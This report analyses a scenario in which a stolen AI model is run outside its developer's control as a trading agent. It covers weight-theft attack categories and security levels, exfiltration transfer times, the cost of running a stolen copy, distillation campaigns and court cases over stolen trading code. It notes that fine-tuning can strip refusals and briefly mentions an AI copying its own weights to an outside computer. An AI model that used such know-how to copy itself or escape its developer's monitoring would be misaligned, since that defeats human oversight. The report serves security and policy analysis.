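# Stolen AI Systems as High-Speed Trading Agents: Model Theft, Redeployment and Market Risk

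## The scenario, its premises and its terms

In the risk scenario this report covers, someone steals an AI system, runs it outside the owner's control and has it trade in a financial market, harming the market or the people who trade there. Most of the relevant work comes from computer security, where researchers study how AI developers can protect their models from theft, and from financial regulation, which has dealt with automated trading for decades. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public record of anyone carrying out the whole sequence. Some parts have happened separately, and others exist only in simulations or arguments.

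Suppose a company has trained a large language model, a program that learned from a large amount of text to answer questions, write computer code and operate other software. The company sells access to the model over the internet and watches for misuse. A group obtains a copy without permission and runs it on rented computers, where the company cannot monitor it or switch it off. The group writes software that gives the model share prices and news and lets it trade through a dozen brokerage accounts without anyone approving each order. For some weeks the accounts make and lose small sums. Then a false report about a small company appears online, and the model sells that company's shares from all twelve accounts within the same few seconds. The price drops, and other investors, who don't know why, sell too. The price recovers within the hour, but the people who sold at the bottom have lost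 money. A fall and recovery this quick is called a flash crash.

Nobody in this group meant to cause a crash. A different group might have written the false report itself.

For the story to describe a real danger, six claims have to hold:

1. Someone can take an AI system from its owner and run it elsewhere.
2. Taken code is useful in markets to someone other than its owner.
3. A general AI model can trade, and at speed.
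4. Theft gives the taker an advantage over what he could have had lawfully.
5. The trading harms others, by accident or by design.
6. Existing controls would not stop it.

The harm depends on only some of these premises: a model that somebody can take, a way of making it trade, an effect on other people and a gap in the controls. The group doesn't need to make money, since an agent that trades badly can still knock a price down. Profit matters for motive, because few people would accept the trouble and legal risk for a trader that loses money. This raises the question of whether anyone who took code has ever profited from it. The claim about advantage matters for deciding how to respond. If the group could have rented or downloaded an equally good model, the harm to the market would have been the same, and regulators should worry about AI traders in general rather than stolen ones.

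The six claims are also less likely to be true together than individually. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance of all six would be about 26 per cent. They are surely not independent, because a group able to steal a closely guarded model can probably also get past a broker's checks. The figure therefore only illustrates how quickly a chain of plausible steps becomes unlikely.

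### Weights, source code and scaffold

"Stealing the code" of an AI system can mean taking its weights, its source code or its scaffold, and these give a thief very different capabilities.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it responds to any input. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes of storage. It also cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Anyone who copies the weights gets the result of that spending without training the model themselves. According to RAND, they then need only two more things to use the model freely: computers to run it on, and its architecture, the plan for how the numbers fit together, which they might be able to infer from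 the weights.

The developer's account checks and monitoring run on its own servers, so these safeguards do not apply to a stolen copy of the weights. The model's training to refuse certain requests is stored in the weights, but *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) argues that an attacker who has them can cheaply unlock whatever the model is able to do by training it a little further. The weights do not include current prices, a record of what the trader owns, or market access, which is the ability to send orders to an exchange, usually through a broker that is responsible for them.

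An AI system's source code is the human-readable software that trains, runs or directs the model. Code for running a model is of little use without the weights. Training code is worth more because it records how the developer got its results, but the thief still has to do the training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, describes a weight file as giving "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. For a buyer with those resources, the method may be more valuable than the weights because it also improves every later model. A group with a dozen brokerage accounts lacks those resources, though it could sell the method to someone who has them.

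A trading firm's source code often contains the strategy itself, meaning which signals to watch, when to buy, and how to send orders quickly. Someone who steals the code therefore gets a large part of the firm's way of making money. An AI developer's training code contains nothing comparable, so lessons from stolen trading code may not apply to stolen AI models.

The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it data, memory, tools and the power to act. The group in the hypothetical wrote its own, but it could have downloaded most of one. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examines 15 academic designs for trading agents built on language models. In a typical design, the model acts as analyst, researcher, manager and trader, in turn or in parallel. The most widely used design has more than 100,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site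 GitHub. Seven of the 15 have public code. None of those seven includes the part that sends orders to a market, and none has code outside the model that enforces a loss limit or a cap on holdings, so users who want these features have to add them.

A scaffold does nothing without a model, but it will work with almost any model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count scaffolds among the know-how that developers may want to protect, because good ones let small teams get more out of models that anyone can download. So although ordinary scaffolds are free, a firm's private one might be worth stealing.

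### A market in five lines

Exchanges commonly match buyers with sellers through an order book, which lists standing offers by price. Here is a short one for an invented share.

| Offer | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $100.02 | 400 |
| Buy | $100.00 | 300 |
| Buy | $99.98 | 500 |
| Buy | $99.90 | 700 |
| Buy | $99.50 | 1,000 |

The bid is the highest price anyone offers to pay, $100.00, and the ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, $100.02. The two-cent difference is the spread, from which market makers earn their money, according to *Spread*, a short guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Article 4 Definitions*, from the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, defines a market maker as someone who continuously stands ready to buy and sell with his own capital at prices he sets. If he buys 300 shares at the bid and sells them at the ask,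 he earns $6. The danger is that news breaks in between, and a faster trader may see it first and sell to him at $100.00 before he can cancel his offer to buy. Much of the value of speed in markets comes from races like this.

Now someone sends an order to sell 2,000 shares at once, at whatever price is available. The exchange fills it from the best bid downwards: 300 shares at $100.00, 500 at $99.98, 700 at $99.90 and the last 500 at $99.50. The average price is

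(300 × 100.00 + 500 × 99.98 + 700 × 99.90 + 500 × 99.50) ÷ 2,000 = 199,670 ÷ 2,000 = $99.835.

The seller received 16.5 cents a share less than the original bid, or $330 less in all. Other traders are affected more, because the best bid has fallen by 50 cents to $99.50 and the spread has widened from two cents to 52. The next person to sell will get a lower price than this seller did.

A limit order, which sets the worst price the trader will accept, would have reduced this effect. With a limit of $99.90, the seller would have sold 1,500 shares and left the other 500 on the book as a new offer at that price. Selling more slowly also helps because new buyers arrive, and the same 2,000 shares sold over an afternoon might fetch close to $100 each. Dividing the order among accounts does not help if the pieces arrive together. The twelve accounts in the hypothetical, selling 2,000 shares between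 them in one second, use up the same bids as a single seller would. All this depends on the depth of the book, and an order for 2,000 shares of a very large company would hardly move the price.

### Fast, slower and slow enough to read

The European legal text that ESMA publishes defines algorithmic trading broadly, as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines details such as whether to place an order, when, at what price and in what quantity, with little or no human intervention. Software that only routes orders to an exchange does not count. The definition covers both a pension fund's program that sells a million shares in small pieces through the day and the agent in the hypothetical scenario.

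High-frequency trading (HFT) is algorithmic trading whose profit depends on reacting within microseconds to milliseconds (millionths to thousandths of a second). The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading*, a briefing for the US Congress, notes that neither of the two main American market regulators has defined the term. The EU's definition has three conditions. The trader must use equipment meant to cut latency (the delay between an event in the market and the order's arrival at the exchange), such as a server in or near the exchange's data centre. The system must handle individual orders without a person, and it must send messages (orders, quotes and cancellations) at a high rate. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017), in the version that remains in force in the United Kingdom, sets the threshold at an average of two messages a second in any one instrument,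 or four a second across all instruments on a trading venue. Two a second comes to 61,200 messages over a trading day of eight and a half hours.

Software can easily reach that count, but a newcomer would find the equipment condition harder to meet. A general language model has the further handicap of working through text. An agent that reads a headline, reasons about it and then places an order is likely to need seconds, or thousands of milliseconds, so it would lose every race to hit a market maker's outdated offer.

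A language model may still be quick enough for other purposes, such as trading on news. In 2000 a fake press release about Emulex, an American technology company, wiped out $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes, as Wang and Saxena recount. A trader that took ten seconds to read the release and sell would have acted when only about 1% of that time had passed. Whether the model counts as "high-speed" in this scenario therefore depends on the comparison, because it is slow beside other trading machines but fast beside people reading the news.

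Agents of the second sort already trade lawfully. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported in September that the American broker Robinhood was offering its customers trading agents that run on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The "millions" are the customers who will have access to the agents. *Sztuczna inteligencja będzie zarządzać kontami tradingowymi u klientów Robinhooda*, in the Polish financial newspaper Parkiet, reports that about 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents since May, when Robinhood first let them connect outside agents. By default, the customer approves each trade. The software becomes a trading agent in the strict sense, one that decides on and places orders without a person approving each one, only when the customer turns this approval off. The agent can spend only what the customer has moved into a separate account. One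 of the OpenAI models is free to use until the end of 2026, so a thief selling access to a stolen model would have to compete with a free one until then.

### Hard cases

A case belongs to the scenario if someone with no right to an AI system, or to an essential part of one, runs it outside the owner's control and lets it place trading orders. Several situations do not fit this definition neatly.

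One case is the employee who leaves with code he wrote. The employer usually owns that code and may protect it as a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. If he copies the files and trades with them, the case falls within the scenario. Techniques he remembers are harder to classify. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some valuable techniques are small enough for one person to memorise, and no clear line separates these from the skill that any experienced programmer takes to the next job.

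A customer who uses an ordinary paid account to run a trading scheme that the developer's terms of use forbid falls outside the definition. He has misused the model, but it still runs on the developer's computers, and the developer can close his account. He falls within the definition if he also collects the model's answers and trains his own model on them (distillation), because he then has a model that the developer cannot switch off.

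Stolen access lies between misuse and theft. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The decoy captured the instructions of an attack program that seeks out other people's models and uses them to plan break-ins, for as many as 100,000 steps without human approval. The model's owner pays for the computing, and the hijacker stays anonymous. Such access is also sold. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*, reports that Google's researchers found access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models on sale at discounts of up to 97 per cent. Neither account mentions trading, and a hijacker never holds the weights, so the owner can still cut off access. Even so, the sale of access weakens the case for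 stealing weights, because a group that wanted a leading model's help with its trades while hiding its identity could apparently buy it for a few dollars and use it until somebody noticed.

*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* lists theft and publication alongside the possibility that an AI system might copy its own weights to an outside computer. That last case is a different problem from the one considered here because no person takes the weights.

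An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to run. RAND notes that once a model is public, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of it. The lawful user of such a model has stolen nothing, yet he can do everything else that the group in the hypothetical did. He can run the model on his own machines, out of the developer's sight, with whatever scaffold and instructions he likes. If his agent dumps 2,000 shares into a thin order book, the price falls just as far as it would if the model were stolen. For anyone who could have used an open-weight model instead, theft adds the difference in trading ability between the stolen model and the best free one.

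## How an AI model is stolen or copied, and what it takes to run the copy

The first of the six claims is that someone can take an AI system from its owner and run it elsewhere. This is harder than copying ordinary software because the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, their owners guard them, and running them requires expensive machines. Distillation avoids the need to steal the weights by training another model on the original's outputs.

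### Attackers and security levels

For its 2024 study of weight theft, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies (those with the most capable models), and listed 38 kinds of attack that could bring someone closer to a model's weights. RAND included an attack if it found evidence that someone had used it against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them knew of examples that had never become public. The 38 attacks fall into nine categories:

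- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- getting hold of an employee's credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for example through a less secure copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
- eavesdropping and other unusual access to data or networks
- physical access to the machines
- attacks on suppliers
- bribing, blackmailing or planting people

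Most of these attacks are ordinary computer crime or spying. The length of the list matters because many of them are separate ways to get the same file. A company's strong passwords won't stop someone from stealing the weights from a supplier that holds a badly protected copy.

RAND also sorts attackers into five grades by their resources and pairs each grade with a security level (SL) meant to withstand it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which come to this:

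| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months; an insider has less skill but far more access | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| Leading state hackers, standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
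| Top state hackers, top priority | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. A company at SL1 relies mostly on the protections that come with modern cloud services. SL2 requires thorough basic security, such as keeping the weights only on servers and logging every sensitive use of them, but does not address insider threats. At SL3, fewer people can access the weights, and they do so through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 moves the critical protections from software into specialised hardware, and at SL5 the stored weights sit on a network with no outside connection. In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

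RAND's experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about the highest security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

A company that meets a given security level can still lose its weights, because RAND says only that a system at that level will "likely" stop an operation of the matching grade. If a defence stops 95 per cent of attempts and twenty groups each try once, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. RAND makes the same point about its feasibility estimates for each attack, which also refer to single operations.

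### Secrets that fit in a sentence

The 2026 RAND study extends the scheme from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 kinds of attack, six of them new. The new ones include questioning people who don't realise what they are giving away, learning from former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. These methods would not capture a terabyte of weights, but they may be enough to steal a training technique that can be explained in two sentences.

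The study defines five security levels for insights, which match the same five grades of attacker and add to the measures for weights. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, which means that fewer people know each secret and hardly anyone knows all of them. This disrupts research more than guarding a file does, because researchers do better work when they talk to each other. From the fourth level up, the measures could include shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on travel. A company might therefore reasonably protect its weights to level 4 and its insights only to level 2.

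The experts rated several attacks feasible even for amateurs, including the use of exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees. These attacks succeed because the defender has been careless. The experts worried most about human sources, against which technical controls do little.

Most training secrets would be useless to the group in the hypothetical. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that techniques applied after a model's main training are an exception, because they are cheap enough for a small team to use on a public model. Someone who learned how a developer tunes its models for financial work might get part of the benefit without taking any weights.

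### How well developers guard their models

There is little public evidence of how secure AI companies actually are. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis published on Substack, frontier AI companies are at roughly SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an undated forum post, quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as claiming to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights, including attempts by organised criminals and corporate spies. That description also matches SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends levels from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do, but does not show which level the company has reached.

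This evidence comes from Anthropic's description of its own defences and an outside analysis on Substack, not from an independent audit. The Substack analysis also lists lapses. It reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release, when the model was open only to selected organisations. The group was able to use the model but did not get its weights. However, the route, through a supplier with legitimate access, is one of RAND's nine categories, and a company that leaves it open to unauthorised use may also have left it open to other attacks, such as theft of the weights.

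Work on the highest level, SL5, has only begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first revision of the requirements data centres would have to meet to resist the most capable states. The forum post's author thinks SL3 is appropriate for current models and that real assurance would take SL5. The author also thinks a cautious company shouldn't adopt SL5 on its own, partly because less cautious competitors would put it under pressure.

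If SL3 is about right, a company's security ought to stop most gangs that want a trading machine, since they would usually fall in the second or third grade. Most states that could get through have little reason to steal a model to trade shares. North Korea is an exception, because its hackers already steal money for the government, and RAND cites estimates that it spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. An employee could also steal the model. SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, but RAND's experts broadly agreed that they remain a significant risk. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted the number cut to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or impossible.

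### Getting a terabyte out of the building

The size of the file is itself a form of protection. The time needed to copy a model over a network is

time = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second.

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters (another name for the weights), each stored in one byte, fills a file of 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. Transferring the file takes 2.3 hours at one gigabit a second, or 9.7 days at ten megabits a second. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, put the weights of today's leading models at several terabytes. The table adds a four-terabyte file for comparison.

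| Outgoing speed | 1.05 terabytes | 4 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.3 hours | 8.9 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 23 hours | 3.7 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.7 days | 37 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 97 days | 370 days |

A thief with a fast connection can finish copying the model overnight, before anyone looks at the logs, but with a slow one the theft takes weeks, and the security team has more time to notice unexplained data leaving the servers. RAND therefore includes limits on the rate of outgoing data at SL4, enforced by hardware so that someone who takes over the software cannot lift them.

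A business can tolerate such a limit because serving customers requires sending out only the model's answers, which are tiny compared with its weights. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and RAND estimates that four tokens equal about three words. If a token takes up about five bytes, a line capped at ten megabits a second can still carry 250,000 tokens a second, or nearly 190,000 words.

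RAND's experts disagree about the cap. Some called it extremely useful and nearly free, while others said it would fail and seriously obstruct legitimate work. The arithmetic supports the first group only if the cap applies to all outgoing traffic combined, because ten separate lines at ten megabits per second each would cut the transfer from 9.7 days to about one. Engineers also have good reasons to move weights, for instance to a new data centre, and a thief could use any exemption made for them to copy the weights faster. A network cap can't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so RAND also wants guards and searches for unauthorised devices.

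### What the copy needs to run

To run a stolen model at a useful speed, a thief needs specialised chips with enough fast memory to hold its weights. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves computation, but all the parameters must stay loaded because any of them may be needed for the next token.

Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. A server usually has eight of them, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes, which is enough to hold the 1.05-terabyte model with 78 gigabytes to spare.

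The model uses the spare memory to store intermediate results for every token of the text it is working on. Suppose it has 80 layers and keeps 2,048 one-byte numbers per token in each layer. That is 163,840 bytes per token, or 16.4 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens, and the server could process four such texts at once. One server could therefore be enough for the group in the hypothetical, which has one agent and twelve accounts, while a company with millions of customers needs thousands of servers.

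At an assumed rent of $3 an hour for each chip, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 for a year of continuous use. Running it only while the American stock market is open, 6.5 hours a day on 252 days a year, would cost about $39,000. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve both the file size and the number of chips needed, but would usually make the model somewhat less accurate. The hardware is therefore too expensive for a teenager working alone but affordable for a criminal group, provided that the group can find a company willing to rent it the chips with few checks.

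The group would still pay far more for each answer than the owner does. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model costs less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. To match that price on a server costing $24 an hour, the group would have to produce 4.8 million tokens an hour, or about 1,300 a second, around the clock. Developers reach that volume by serving many customers at once. A single trading agent produces a small fraction of it, so most of the chips' capacity goes unused.

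It would also need people who know how to run such a system. Free software for running large models exists, but it may not suit a stolen model with an unusual design. Developers also have methods for making their models run quickly, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count among the insights worth protecting. A copy running on improvised software might work perfectly well but be much slower than the original.

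### What thieves have taken so far

RAND counts one known case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the time leaked irreversibly. The clear case is Meta's language model LLaMA. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. The largest version had 65 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 130 gigabytes, which takes 17 minutes to copy at a gigabit a second. The second case, in January 2024, involved a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak.

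People outside Meta got LLaMA's weights and ran them, but they didn't break into a guarded data centre, since Meta had already sent out copies. Neither leak shows much about how hard it is to take a model that never leaves its owner's servers.

Other thieves have taken material that could help someone build a model, but not a model itself. Toner describes a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. She also describes the theft in April 2026 of four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies. The Mercor theft shows that attackers can remove terabytes from a company in the AI supply chain, and the file that the scenario needs is about that size.

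The best-documented insider is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the Justice Department's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded it to his own computer. The pages described Google's AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The department's account mentions no model weights, and Ding could not have run a Google model with only the designs and knowledge of software he took.

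He apparently wanted to build the machine himself. While still at Google he founded a company in China, and Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes one of the company's documents on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The word "just" probably understates the expense of building a supercomputer. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his identity card at Google to make it look as if he was in the office.

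A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August that a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, had thrown out the espionage convictions. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, at the time of the uploads, that he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The judge thought the usual range of zero to six months was too low.

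Chhabria's August ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint. Both descriptions could be true if Ding persisted for a year without much skill. It is worrying that a feeble effort got that far at Google. Still, 2,000 pages of plain text take up only a few megabytes and pass through a ten-megabit line in about five seconds, so Ding didn't face the long transfer time that helps protect model weights.

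### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation avoids the obstacle. The copier trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to a large number of prompts. Toner traces the method to Google researchers in 2015, who applied it to image and speech models. Developers routinely use it on their own products. Google, for example, used larger Gemini models to train its small, cheap Gemini Flash models.

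In the original method the student sees more than the teacher's answer. It sees the probability that the teacher gives to every possible answer. If the teacher's probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the student's are q₁, q₂ and so on, training adjusts the student to make

−(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + …)

as small as possible, and this happens when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose a teacher reads that a company has cut its profit forecast and gives an 85 per cent chance that the share price falls, 12 per cent that it stays put and 3 per cent that it rises. A student that sees only the word "falls" learns the likeliest outcome. One that sees all three numbers also learns how sure to be, and a trader would need to know that before deciding how much to sell.

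A customer of a commercial model often gets only the text of its answers. The copier can compensate by collecting more answers and by using prompts that make the model write out its reasoning. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a February 2026 letter in which OpenAI told a congressional committee that Chinese developers had gone beyond collecting such reasoning. OpenAI said they now combined generated training data with large-scale data cleaning and further training on which answers to prefer.

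RAND lists a related attack, model extraction, separately from distillation. In its pure form, extraction means working out the weights from the model's answers. Rough arithmetic suggests that nobody is likely to recover a whole leading model this way. If a model chooses each token from 100,000 possibilities, one token carries at most 16.6 bits of information, and an answer of 500 tokens at most 8,300. The weights in the example contain 8.4 trillion bits. Recovering them exactly could take a billion answers even if every bit of every answer revealed something new about the weights, and real answers reveal far less. A copier who only wants similar behaviour doesn't need the exact weights, so this limit doesn't apply to distillation.

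Distillation gives the copier a different model with some of the same abilities. Toner told the Senate that it can speed up or replace certain stages of training but cannot "steal" a model wholesale. The student model is likely to be weak on anything the copier didn't think to ask the teacher model about, and its abilities also depend on the quality of the model the copier started with. It may also lack the teacher's safeguards. This is one of the main complaints in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), because a student that learns how to do something doesn't automatically learn when to refuse.

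Some of the losses may not matter for a trading agent. The group in the hypothetical has no use for a model that writes poetry or knows biology. It could ask the larger model only about company news and accounts, then train a small student on the answers that runs on one chip instead of eight. This seems more realistic for the group than stealing a terabyte from a company at SL3. The group would still need a model to start from, some computing power and at least one person who has trained models before.

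### The accusations of 2026

Most of what the public knows about unauthorized distillation comes from a dispute between American and Chinese companies, and none of it concerns trading. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, perhaps no more than a busy programmer has in a few weeks, so a limit on each account would not have stopped them. At RAND's 2024 estimate of running costs, 16 million answers of 500 tokens each would have cost at most $40,000 to produce. Customers pay more than that, but Toner puts the cost of training a leading model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

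OpenAI had complained to Congress about DeepSeek earlier the same month. Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers had already seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. The American government then took up the complaint, with a White House memo in April describing "industrial-scale" campaigns. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies in an advisory. It lists which models each company targeted and how the company disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

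Distillation campaigns have also grown. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, of the largest it had seen. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a short news summary and a weak source, reports that one Alibaba operation involved 151 million exchanges. It adds that some of the labs bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. If that is right, blocking accounts can solve only part of the problem, because a lab can copy a model without ever contacting its developer.

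China rejects these accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes a Chinese threat of "countermeasures" if the United States uses the allegations to hold back Chinese AI. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's earlier accusation when CNN's *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) covered Anthropic's February one. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered the June accusation. That article, in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and accused Anthropic of trying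 to "kick away the ladder".

Tian's charge about motives has some basis. Anthropic competes with these companies, and Liu notes that the company used the accusations to argue for American limits on chip exports, which it already supported. The account totals come from Anthropic's own records, and outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts. But large-scale distillation probably did take place, since three American developers and three government agencies have now described the same practice, and a general denial does not explain the 24,000 accounts.

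How much the Chinese companies gained from it is much less certain. Toner thinks it gave them some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason they have kept up. In the White House memo, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the official Michael Kratsios argues that models built on such "fragile foundations" may prove unreliable as developers get better at blocking the practice, though he had an interest in discouraging it. It is also unclear whether the government can discourage it. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, did not expect its plan to worry Chinese labs much.

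### Is distillation theft?

People who call distillation theft point out that the copier takes the results of another developer's expensive work, against that developer's stated wishes, to compete with it. Mahmood's written testimony to a House committee in April 2026 lists distillation among the ways of stealing American AI. The means were often dishonest too. Anthropic, for example, does not offer Claude in China, so the labs it accuses would have had to hide who they were. Toner says distillation might legally count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data.

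The case against calling this theft is that a customer who pays for an answer receives only the answer, while the owner keeps the model, the weights and the secret of how it made them. Toner describes the developers' complaint as one about their terms of service, which makes it a breach of contract. The developers are also badly placed to call it theft because, as Computer Weekly points out, many people accuse them of training their models on other people's work without permission. Tom's Hardware adds a case in the other direction, in which the American company Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi, among other models, to generate early training data for its own.

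The charge that American developers did the same to authors undercuts their indignation, but it is a weak defence of copying their models, since both acts can be wrong. It is more useful to separate the copying from how the copier got access. Opening thousands of accounts under false names, or paying for them with stolen cards, is fraud however the answers are used. Training on honestly obtained answers looks much more like breaking a promise. On this view, a trader who distilled a model through one paid account in his own name would owe the developer damages at most.

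## Court cases over stolen trading code

There seems to be no court case about an AI model stolen for trading. The closest cases involve employees of trading firms who took source code or data. They are relevant to the second claim, that taken code is useful in markets to someone other than its owner.

Trading firms build their strategies on signals that predict prices, known as alphas. *Quant Firm’s $1 Billion Code Is Focus of Rare Criminal Case* (Dolmetsch, 2025) reprints a made-up example that Headlands Technologies, a Chicago trading firm, wrote for a lawsuit. In the example, the prices of precious-metal futures beginning with the letter P usually drop at 2:30 pm on Tuesdays and rise again at 2:32. (A future is a contract to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now.) The alpha detects this pattern by combining several smaller functions, which Headlands calls atoms. The firm's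 system then sells platinum and palladium futures at 2:29 and buys them back at 2:31. Anyone who copied this code would have a complete plan for making money for as long as the pattern lasted.

### Two programmers and one appeals court

Sergey Aleynikov was a programmer at Goldman Sachs from 2007 to 2009. He left for Teza Technologies, a new high-frequency trading firm that offered to triple his $400,000 salary. Before leaving, he uploaded some of Goldman's trading code to an outside server, and he later downloaded it to his own computer. FBI agents arrested him on 3 July 2009, two days after Goldman reported him. He admitted copying code but said he had meant to take only open-source software, which anyone may use.

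The charges concerned the copying of the code. Soon after the arrest, a prosecutor told the court that Goldman feared somebody could use the program to manipulate markets, a scenario close to the one considered here. A few days later, the bank's chief financial officer told investors that any losses would be "very, very immaterial". Both statements could be true, because the code might hurt other traders without costing Goldman much. There is no sign that Aleynikov or Teza ever traded with the code, so nobody learned whether the fear was justified.

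A federal jury convicted Aleynikov in December 2010, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison. In February 2012 the federal appeals court for New York, the Second Circuit, ordered his acquittal on the same day it heard his appeal. The judges ruled only that neither of the two laws in the case covered what he had done. The National Stolen Property Act applies to stolen goods moved across state lines, and the judges held that code sent over a network is not a "good". The Economic Espionage Act at that time covered only trade secrets related to a product made for or placed in commerce. It did not cover Goldman's trading system because Goldman used the system privately and had no plans to sell it.

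New York State then prosecuted Aleynikov for the same copying. In 2015 a jury found him guilty of unlawfully using secret scientific material, but the trial judge threw out the verdict, partly because the state had not proved that he made a "tangible" copy. A higher court restored the conviction in 2017, reasoning that a disc or a thumb drive is plainly tangible. The state's highest court agreed in 2018. Aleynikov received no prison time beyond the year he had already served.

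Samarth Agrawal's case began a few months after Aleynikov's. He worked in New York for the French bank Société Générale, which gave him access to its high-frequency trading code in 2009. While still at the bank, he accepted a job at a competing firm, Tower Research Capital, and described two of the bank's trading systems to people there. He also printed hundreds of pages of code and took them home to New Jersey in a backpack, and security cameras recorded him doing it. Tower expected him to build similar systems, but FBI agents arrested him in April 2010, on the day he was due to start. The code therefore helped him get the job but apparently produced no trading profits.

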